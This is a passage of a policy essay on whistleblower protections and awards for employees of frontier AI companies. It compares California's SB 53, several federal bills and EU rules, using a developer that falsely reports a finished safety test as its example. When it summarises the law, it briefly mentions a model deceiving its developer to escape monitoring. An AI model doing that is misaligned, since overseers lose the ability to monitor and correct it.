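The bans also leave out some serious dangers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, which discusses an earlier draft of SB 53, gives the hypothetical example of a model that helps terrorists build conventional explosives and a company that lies about the test results. The final law still does not list conventional explosives.

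### Penalties and enforcement

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). A maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but owes nothing under this section.

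Late changes weakened SB 53. According to a California Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

The law also provides no routine way to check whether companies comply. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025). Journalists would often need an insider's help for those reports too.

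Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of employees' reports, without names, which will provide the first official figures on them. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the kind of conduct SB 53 addresses, but it argues deception under the state's older law on business practices, which is not limited to catastrophic risks.

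### Who can report, and to whom

SB 53's whistleblower rules start at section 1107 of California's Labor Code. They protect a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include catastrophic harm, injuries caused by losing control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

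An engineer who runs tests for bioweapons risk should qualify. A colleague who maintains the servers and noticed the crash probably would not, and neither would a press officer who helped write the false report. The definition does not mention former employees.

A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a person with authority over them. They can also tell another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. A company lawyer who handles complaints but has no role in managing these risks may not qualify as a recipient. Journalists and outside evaluators do not qualify, so the rules would not directly protect the kind of contact with METR that featured in OpenAI's October dismissals.

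A developer may not use a contract or policy to block these reports and must tell covered employees about their rights. An exit agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop a safety engineer from contacting the attorney general about a false claim, though it might still stop the engineer from criticising the company in public.

The false-statement ban also makes it safer to hand over the log, which may contain trade secrets. LawAI explains that a 2016 federal law gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Before SB 53, an engineer might have struggled to name a law that a false blog post violated.

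Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

This could help with the problem Homewood and colleagues describe, that senior managers and directors do not know whether staff follow the framework. But waiting a quarter could be too long if a launch is three weeks away.

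### Whether the employee has to allege a catastrophe

SB 53 protects employees who report a safety concern if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules for developers (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025). Sayidali and colleagues write that the law protects safety disclosures only where the risk reaches the catastrophic threshold, but that is true only of the first ground.

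A materially false statement about following the framework violates those rules, so a covered employee can report it without claiming that the model is dangerous. The employee only needs a reasonable belief that a violation occurred, so the engineer could still have legal protection if the missing 80 results later turned up on another server.

Employees outside the covered group, such as the colleague who maintains the servers, can report the false claim under the protection of an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. LawAI calls it the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies. It protects workers in California who report a violation of any law to the government or inside their company, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report violations of SB 53 itself.

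SB 53's ban on false statements may therefore protect most employees more than its whistleblower rules do. The ban made these statements illegal, so reporting them is covered by a law that already protected nearly all California workers.

When a company breaks no law, SB 53's protection still depends on the catastrophic threshold. Suppose a developer finishes its tests, reports them honestly and releases a model that an engineer believes could help someone kill 20 people. SB 53 would not protect the engineer's warning, because 20 deaths fall below the threshold.

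### If the company retaliates

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue in a California court. The burden of proof is the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley, so the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. An employee who wins may also recover legal fees.

The most useful remedy may be a temporary court order issued before the final decision. To grant it, the judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from using their rights. The order stays in force if the company appeals.

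The engineer in the earlier example has a $4 million equity grant that vests over four years. If the company fires the engineer after one year and the lawsuit lasts two, an order keeping the engineer employed during the lawsuit could save $2 million in equity. That would reduce the cost of reporting far more than a promise of compensation years later. But the law lets a company discipline someone for unrelated conduct, so the two sides would probably argue from the start about why the engineer was fired.

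SB 53 sets no formula for lost pay and does not mention lost equity, although employees can also seek remedies under other laws.

### What the federal bill would add

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role. According to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), they could report:

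- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect someone who reports a danger even if the company has broken no law, which LawAI considers the bill's most important feature. The danger would not have to threaten 50 lives. The report could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a manager.

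An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

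The bill would also stop companies from making people sign away these rights. A company could not force an employee into arbitration, where a private arbitrator would settle the dispute out of public view.

Double back pay might not cover all of an AI engineer's income, much of which is equity. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44–57% of it in equity. They support the bill but warn that courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity.

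Suppose the engineer with the $4 million grant also earns $300,000 a year and wins a retaliation case two years after being fired. By then, the engineer has lost $600,000 in salary and $2 million in equity.

| What counts as back pay | Double back pay | Compared with the $2.6 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Salary only | $1.2 million | 46% |
| Salary and equity | $5.2 million | 200% |

Compensatory damages might reduce the shortfall in the first row. Even in the second row, the money would go only to an employee whom the company had punished, whether or not the tip exposed anything, so it would not be an award. An employee who reported a major deception and escaped punishment would get nothing.

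### A false claim that breaks no federal law

Whether the federal bill would protect the engineer with the crashed test depends partly on whom the developer misled. If the developer told investors that the test was complete, it may have committed securities fraud. If it told a federal agency the same thing to win a contract, it may have violated the False Claims Act. The engineer could report either as a violation of federal law.

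Protection is less certain if the company made the statement only in a blog post. Federal law bans deceptive commercial practices, so the engineer might reasonably believe the post was illegal if it was likely to mislead customers. But a general statement about safety testing, on a page few customers read, may not break any federal law.

The engineer would then have to rely on the danger test, which is poorly suited to an unfinished evaluation. If the first 120 tasks showed that the model could help someone make a pathogen, the engineer could describe a specific danger. If they showed no such risk, the engineer knows only that nobody ran the last 80 and that the company lied about it. A court might not consider that a substantial and specific danger.

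The engineer would also have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues object that the bill does not define an appropriate response, and that employers could cite almost any response as a defence. A developer might say, for example, that it had scheduled the missing 80 tasks for the week after release.

The bill would therefore protect warnings about danger more broadly than SB 53 does, but it would give less protection to an employee who knows only that a public claim is false.

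### Where the federal proposals stand

The Senate sent Grassley's bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day he introduced it. An undated tracking page, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists no further action. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chair in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office.

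In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extends the protections to contractors, but the original bill already covers them. Submitting an amendment does not guarantee a vote, and the Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists dozens of others submitted to the same bill. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

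A third version is in the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It was still a draft in August, when another bill that could matter to whistleblowers, the FRONTIER Act, was awaiting a committee session. In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reports on the push to hold that session.

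The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) borrows heavily from SB 53. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It would also bar frontier developers from knowingly making false statements about their compliance in the report they publish with a new model. This ban is narrower than California's because it doesn't cover blog posts or careless errors.

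The penalties could be much larger, though, because each day that a violation continues would count as a separate violation. The maximum is again $1 million per violation, so if a false report stayed online for 90 days and a court treated it as a continuing violation, the maximum would be $90 million.

The draft's whistleblower section covers violations of federal law. Because the draft would make a knowingly false compliance report a violation, it would protect an employee who exposed one, even if the employee alleged no danger. The section refers to the law that protects federal employees, which covers substantial and specific dangers, rather than repeating Grassley's danger test. It is unclear how that reference would work for employees of a private company.

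| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Bill in committee | Draft |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Reporting a false compliance claim, with no danger alleged | Protected | Protected only if the claim breaks federal law | Protected if the claim breaks federal law, which the draft extends to compliance reports |
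| Reporting a danger that breaks no law | Protected if catastrophic | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Unclear |
| Compensation for lost pay | No set formula | Double | Double |
| Award | None | None | None |

The draft could also weaken California's protections. It would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Employees in California could then lose the state's ban on false public statements and its early court orders, and the draft's whistleblower section does not provide for such orders.

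### Proposed repairs

Gitau and colleagues propose a long list of changes to Grassley's bill. The most important one for false safety claims would protect people who report violations of state AI laws. The engineer could then rely on SB 53's ban on false statements and still seek double back pay under the federal bill. Gitau and colleagues would also delete the words about failing to respond appropriately, so an employee would have to show only a reasonable belief in the danger.

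They would extend protection to outside evaluators, who may learn that a developer has reported its results selectively. An evaluator at METR, for example, may be neither an employee nor a paid contractor of the developer. They would therefore cover anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or to related safety information.

Other changes would reduce what employees risk by reporting. Back pay would expressly include equity. Courts would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. An employee could get an early court order, as in California. If an employer retaliated by withdrawing support for a foreign employee's visa, the employee could stay and work in the United States while the complaint was pending.

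Gitau and colleagues also want fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that would be up to $100 million. The government would keep this money, but the risk of a fine might discourage a company from firing a whistleblower.

Their most controversial proposal would sometimes protect employees who go public, for example if official channels had failed or the danger was imminent, but it excludes classified information. A test log could still contain trade secrets or instructions that help an attacker, and LawAI warns that overly broad protection for public disclosures could create safety risks. An employee can usually expose a false claim without publishing the log.

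Their list omits a problem for safety engineers, whose job includes reporting failed tests. Employers have sometimes argued that whistleblower laws do not protect routine reports. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted this argument in *Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management*, a case about the law that protects federal employees, and Congress partly reversed the ruling in 2012.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects reports whether or not making them is part of the employee's job. SB 53's own whistleblower rules and Grassley's bill do not say this, but both protect reports to managers without excluding routine ones, so a court should probably reject the argument that reports made as part of the job are unprotected. Still, SB 53's rules cover only people whose work concerns safety risks, and they would achieve little if a court excluded reports made in the course of that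 work. Congress could remove the doubt in Grassley's bill by copying section 1102.5's wording.

### The European rules

Since August 2026, the European Union's general Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report violations of the EU's AI Act, through each member country's law. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. In some circumstances it also protects people who go public, such as when an authority has failed to act on their report.

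The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, has had an online tool for anonymous reports since November 2025. Gitau and colleagues describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. Such a channel should make it easier for a report to reach someone who understands a test log. Grassley's bill would not create one.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Neither the Act nor the EU whistleblower directive gives the whistleblower a share of the fine.

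An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool to report a false claim about a model on sale in Europe, but would find it much harder to use European employment protections to challenge a dismissal in California.

### What protection can do without an award

Under the first section's decision rule, an employee who is offered no award reports only if the moral satisfaction, m, exceeds the expected cost, C. In that section's example, m was $100,000 and C was $800,000, so protection would have to remove more than seven-eighths of the cost for the employee to report.

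A right to sue is unlikely to do that. Suppose the engineer would recover the whole $800,000 by winning a retaliation case and pays nothing for a lawyer. With a 60% chance of winning, the expected cost of reporting is still $320,000, so the engineer stays silent. The engineer would report only if the chance of winning exceeded 87.5%. The real threshold would be higher, because compensation comes late and does not repair friendships with colleagues. Early court orders are more promising because they could prevent some of the loss.

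Protection would make a bigger difference to someone with a stronger moral motive. An employee with the same costs who valued exposing the false claim at $400,000 would stay silent without protection, but would report if protection offered a 60% chance of full compensation. However, Dyck and colleagues found no such effect after Sarbanes-Oxley in their small sample.

A legislature could combine protection with an award. If the engineer had a 60% chance of full compensation for retaliation, an expected award of just over $220,000 would be enough, compared with more than $700,000 without any protection.

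## Proposals to pay AI whistleblowers, and what they would pay

SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bills don't offer awards, but a few researchers have proposed them. Another bill in Congress would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips. The size of an award for exposing a false safety claim would depend on how heavily the law punishes that claim.

### The proposal for an AI whistleblower office

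Beri and Baker want a government office that would take tips from the whole AI industry, investigate them and pay for those that lead to sanctions. They would start from the SEC's award range of 10–30% and go higher unless the fines were very large, because a whistleblower at a top developer may be giving up an exceptionally lucrative career. As an example of the pay available, they cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. They also describe the industry as tight-knit, which makes the social consequences of reporting worse.

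Their own 30 cases support awards only weakly. Money seems to have played a part in 27% of them, but only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure doesn't show that awards fail. Only Harry Markopolos, an outsider who reported Bernie Madoff's investment fraud, may have acted for money alone. The sample is also small and leaves out people who stayed silent, so the recommendation relies more on economic models, experiments and the SEC's record.

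The cases do support another part of the proposal. In at least 40% of them, and perhaps as many as 83%, the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report. A large award is little incentive to someone who thinks a report has almost no chance of success. Beri and Baker therefore want the office to have enough staff to investigate tips properly, and an advice service for employees who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. An engineer who doesn't know whether the safety framework required all 200 tasks could ask the service before risking a career by reporting.

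Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a system in which regulators would have to approve frontier models. It recommends rewarding and protecting frontier developers' employees who blow the whistle, to make the rules easier to enforce.

Advocates for AI whistleblowers have mostly asked for protection rather than payment. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives legislators detailed advice on protection but does not call for awards. Gordon Schnell, a partner at the law firm Constantine Cannon, welcomed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but noted that it lacks the rewards central to other federal programmes. His firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in awards, but most of the studies of payment also suggest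 that it brings in more reports.

### Awards for reporting smuggled chips

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would pay people who report violations of American export controls, especially the diversion of advanced AI chips to countries such as China. According to Lawfare, a whistleblower would receive 10–30% of any resulting penalty, along with confidentiality and protection against retaliation. As in the SEC's whistleblower program, the whistleblower would report to the government and could not sue the company directly.

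Lawfare gives an example of the delay the bill is meant to shorten. The research firm TechInsights found that TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, appeared to have made a chip for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC reported the violation to American authorities after hearing from TechInsights, but by then it had shipped millions of chips. An employee who suspected where the chips were going might have reported it sooner.

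Representative Thomas Kean introduced a House version on November 28, 2025. According to congress.wiki, it would require the government to open a secure reporting portal within 120 days, pay awards from a fund financed by fines, and let noncitizens collect them. The site listed no further progress as of May 2026.

This bill would not pay anyone for exposing a false safety claim, but it shows that some members of both parties are willing to reward AI insiders when there is a clear violation and a fine to share. Chip smuggling also leaves evidence that outsiders can find. For example, TechInsights could examine the Huawei chip itself. An unfinished safety test leaves no such evidence outside the company, so an insider's report of one would be worth more.

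### What a share of the fine would be worth

Suppose California amended SB 53 to award whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the award would be at most $100,000–300,000. If California also copied the SEC's rule that sanctions must exceed $1 million, the whistleblower would get nothing. A developer that skipped the last 80 tasks and reported the test as complete would have committed two violations. Two maximum penalties would total $2 million, which exceeds the threshold, and the award would be $200,000–600,000.

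Beri and Baker also argue that a sanction must outweigh what the company gains by breaking the law. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes, so a $1 million penalty would give it almost no financial reason to delay a launch by a week to finish the test.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, would allow much larger penalties. It was still awaiting a committee session in August. The bill would punish two kinds of false statement about safety testing.

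One ban resembles the one in the Great American AI Act draft. It prohibits knowingly making inaccurate statements about risk assessments or their results in the public report on a new model, but the bill excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The other covers a report to the government. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on how well the developer manages catastrophic risk. Within 30 days, the developer would have to send officials a "post-assessment report" summarising the findings, including whether the developer followed its own safety framework. If this report contains a material misrepresentation or omission, the bill does not expressly require proof that the developer knew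 the truth.

As in the draft, the maximum penalty for violating either rule is $1 million a day. Over 90 days, the penalty could reach $90 million, and a 10–30% award from that amount would be $9–27 million.

The engineer with $3 million of unvested equity and a 40% risk of dismissal has an expected loss of $1.2 million. The last column shows the minimum chance of success the case would need for the expected value of a 20% award to cover that loss.

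| Sanction | Award at 10–30% | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 penalty, $1 million | $100,000–300,000, or nothing with an SEC-style threshold | Not enough even if certain |
| Two SB 53 penalties, $2 million | $200,000–600,000 | Not enough even if certain |
| FRONTIER Act, 90 days, $90 million | $9–27 million | About 7% |
| The same case settled for $9 million | $900,000–2.7 million | 67% |

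The $90 million case would also be worth reporting for an engineer who was sure to be fired, if the chance of success was above 17%. But $90 million is a maximum, and the last row is probably more realistic. A settlement could be far smaller than either. Brian Markus settled with Aerojet for about 0.35% of what he had asked for. The same percentage of $90 million is $315,000, which would fall below an SEC-style threshold.

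Daily penalties would also give an employee a reason to delay reporting. Each day the false report stayed uncorrected could add $100,000–300,000 to the award, so waiting a month might add $3–9 million, and the model would be in use all that time. Congress could reduce awards for delay, as the SEC does, or calculate every award as if the violation had lasted a fixed number of days. The risk that a colleague reports first would also discourage waiting, though less on a team of three.

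All this assumes an award that the FRONTIER Act does not contain. The act's penalties would go to the government, and only the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general could sue for them. The act also doesn't protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the bill grew out of the Great American AI Act framework, but the bill omits that draft's whistleblower section.

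The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public confidentially report a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over one. The list of incidents does not include false statements about testing. Officials would have to review incident reports from developers, but could choose whether to review those from the public.

State penalties are unlikely to make up the difference. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, so a false claim might break the law in several states. But the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act could each override such laws, including the SB 53 ban that a California award would be tied to.

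A false claim that reached only customers could fall to the Federal Trade Commission, which sues companies for deceptive business practices. The commission does not appear to pay whistleblower awards. It also generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, so an award set as a percentage of the fine would often be zero.

### Early and fixed payments

When the fine is small, raising the whistleblower's percentage does not help much. The employee in the first section's example needed an expected award of more than $700,000. Even if the award were 90% of a $1 million penalty, the chance of success would have to be above 78%.

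The Justice Department's Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program of October 2026 instead pays a fixed $10,000–30,000 once a tip leads to criminal charges. According to the Justice Department (2026), the whistleblower remains eligible for a larger award if the case later brings in a large penalty. The programme covers fraud in health care and government benefits, so an employee of an AI company could not use it to report a false safety claim.

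Baker accepts that long waits for payment are a problem, but thinks the new programme is less effective and less transparent than existing ones, which it largely duplicates. Since August 2024 the department has had another programme that rewards tips about corporate crime, including health-care fraud, when the government collects more than $1 million in forfeited assets. Baker doubts that this threshold matters in practice, because the department should focus on the largest frauds anyway.

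That argument applies poorly to AI, because a serious lie about a safety test might lead to a fine of $1 million or less. A threshold could therefore exclude the cases a legislature most wanted to hear about.

However, the new programme's payments are too small for AI. For an engineer on Anthropic's self-reported median pay, $30,000 is less than three weeks' income. Criminal charges are also the wrong trigger for payment, because a false safety claim would more often lead to a civil case. A government could instead pay a fixed sum when an agency confirms that the statement was false, for example by establishing that the run stopped at task 120. The employee would not have to wait for a court to set the fine, and the agency should find it easier to confirm the falsehood than to win a large penalty.

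Suppose the chance of confirmation is 50%. Without protection, the employee who needs an expected award of $700,000 would require a fixed payment of $1.4 million. A 60% chance of full compensation for retaliation would cut the expected award needed to about $220,000, so a payment of about $440,000 would be enough. Ten such payments a year would cost $4.4 million. If the government charged this to the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by May 2025, each would pay about $367,000.

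Protection also helps keep the award smaller than the sanction, which Beri and Baker argue it should always be. Otherwise, a company and an employee could arrange a violation, pay the fine and split the rest of the award. A payment of $1.4 million for a $1 million fine would leave them $400,000. A frontier developer would be foolish to risk its reputation for that amount, but a payment of $440,000 would leave nothing to split.

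With fixed payments, a whistleblower would receive as much for exposing a wrong date in a report as for exposing an invented test result, unless the law limited payments to certain false claims, such as a claim that the company completed a test the framework requires. The government might also pay for a tip and then lose in court, where the company's lawyers could point out that the main witness had already been paid.

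Fines for retaliation could also fund payments to whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch want the fine to be a proportion of the company's revenue and, ideally, to go to the employee the company punished. If the maximum were the 1% that Gitau and colleagues propose, an employee of a company with $10 billion in revenue could receive up to $100 million. That would strongly deter retaliation, but an employee could then earn far more by being punished than by exposing the lie, and someone who expected to be fired anyway would have a strong reason to file a report first.

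An employee might also earn more by exposing an illegal confidentiality agreement than by exposing the false claim it covers. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under Rule 21F-17 in fiscal 2024, including one with an $18 million penalty. A 10–30% share of that penalty would be $1.8–5.4 million. The agreement is the main evidence, so nobody has to interpret a test log. But this opportunity may be shrinking. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the SEC has given such cases less emphasis.

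### Trade secrets and dangerous information

Awards could tempt employees to take more documents than they need. The log of a bioweapons test may contain both the model's answers and the company's testing methods, and someone hoping for $9 million might copy all of it to be safe. A careless transfer could expose trade secrets or help an attacker.

But the engineer can show that a test stopped early with only the number of completed tasks, the time of the crash and enough detail to identify the run. An award programme could ask for this first and have investigators obtain the rest from the company. It could also reduce the award of anyone who took clearly unnecessary material. That rule would have to be lenient, because an employee who is about to lose access to the company's systems may not have time to choose carefully.

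Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an older law review article, suggests using whistleblowing to deal with AI systems that trade secrecy hides from outsiders.

Safer ways of reporting would reduce the danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which concerns treaties between countries, suggests that employees could report in person at a physically secure building, so that their employer could not block or alter their messages. The same idea could work for an agency that receives sensitive logs. Employees who only want advice can use a service run by Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, to question independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information.

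### What staff are allowed to know

A company that fears large awards could restrict what its staff know, as managers do in the model Texas McCombs describes. Suppose a developer gives four teams 50 tasks each. The first two finish, the third stops after 20 and the fourth never starts. The developer then announces that it completed all 200. Members of the third and fourth teams can tell that the statement is false because they didn't finish their own tasks. Dividing the work hides the lie only if these teams never see the statement, or if they believe somebody else finished their tasks.

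So it matters a good deal whether a company makes its claims in public. Employees could easily compare the FRONTIER Act's public model reports with what they had seen at work. But the post-assessment report would go to the government, and the bill does not require the developer to publish it, so an engineer might never learn about a false statement in it. A simple remedy would be to require developers to show these reports to the staff who did the testing.

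*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes ensuring that potential whistleblowers know enough to recognise a violation. Inspectors could check whether employees know what someone in their role should know. A regulator might require at least two people on a safety team to see a test's full results. This would be a small burden on the developer, which would have good reason to do it anyway, since nobody can manage a safety test properly without knowing whether it is finished.

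Verification does not remove the need for whistleblowers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so officials could quickly notice if the developer misreported them. An employee would be more useful if the developer had deceived the verifier, for example by supplying a summary of 200 results and withholding the raw log the verifier had asked for. Refusing the verifier timely access to records would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

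### Candour inside safety teams

Safety researchers need to be able to say that a test was badly designed or that a result worries them. If a colleague could earn millions by reporting them, they might stop writing these concerns down. This objection is harder to answer than the one about secrecy, because a loss of candour would be difficult to detect and could make the models less safe.

A narrow award would limit the damage. If only false official statements qualified, a message saying "I don't trust this test" would not earn an award by itself. It might still become evidence of what the company knew, and a cautious lawyer might advise staff not to write it. The SEC's limits on awards for compliance staff address a similar worry. Beri and Baker suggest that people who already have strong incentives to find violations, such as auditors, might not need the same awards as everyone else. Extending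 such a limit to safety testers would protect trust within the team but exclude the people most likely to know the truth.

Awards could also discourage an engineer from preventing a false claim. If the engineer reports the crash to a manager in time, the team finishes the test, the company tells the truth and nobody earns an award. But there may be a $90 million case if the engineer waits until the company has published its report. Few people would plan this deliberately, but the award would still give them a reason to wait. The government could reduce the award of anyone who had a safe opportunity to correct the statement and kept quiet. It would be hard to decide whether the opportunity was safe, especially at a company that had recently fired members of its safety staff.

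Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside. This suggests that many employees turn to outsiders after an internal report has failed, and a good internal process could prevent some of those external reports. Awards were rarely available to these whistleblowers, so the pattern doesn't show how they would have behaved if an external report had been worth $9 million.

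Awards could also lead developers to weaken their safety frameworks. LawAI warned that a law protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. Paying for those reports would make the problem worse, because employees could earn money at the company's expense by reporting any specific promise it broke. A developer might replace "we will complete all 200 tasks" with "we will test appropriately". The FRONTIER Act would have officials set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could prevent the vaguest wording, but developers would still have a reason to promise no more than the minimum.

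### Judging the tips

Some critics fear that awards would attract people more interested in penalties than in safety. In a piece on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders compare the SEC's awards to tax farming, the ancient Roman practice of licensing private contractors to collect taxes. The contractors cared mainly about short-term revenue and had little reason to treat taxpayers fairly. With penalties of $1 million a day, lawyers for AI whistleblowers might pursue harmless mistakes that were easy to prove. A government agency that chose which cases to bring could ignore tips about such mistakes, but a qui tam system would let the lawyers pursue them without the agency.

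The agency would need to distinguish harmless mistakes from serious lies. Beri and Baker, like Buccirossi and colleagues, worry less about the number of false tips than about how often false tips succeed. Beri and Baker also cite criticism that the SEC had only 30–50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips, but each might take longer to understand.

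Ganz and Koch say that any agency receiving AI tips should have technical experts or quick access to them. They also recommend deadlines and point to the European Union's rules, which require an acknowledgement within seven days and a substantive reply within three months. Those deadlines would help employees who expect nobody to act on their tips, but a reply that takes three months would arrive after the release if the developer plans to release the model next week.

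The FRONTIER Act would create a new post, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose office could draw on outside experts. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, including to reproduce or validate earlier findings. After a tip about the crashed run, a licensed verifier could examine the log and have the developer run the missing 80 tasks. But the developer would normally choose and pay that verifier, which might be the same one that missed the crash six months earlier. The Under Secretary would do better to insist on a different one.
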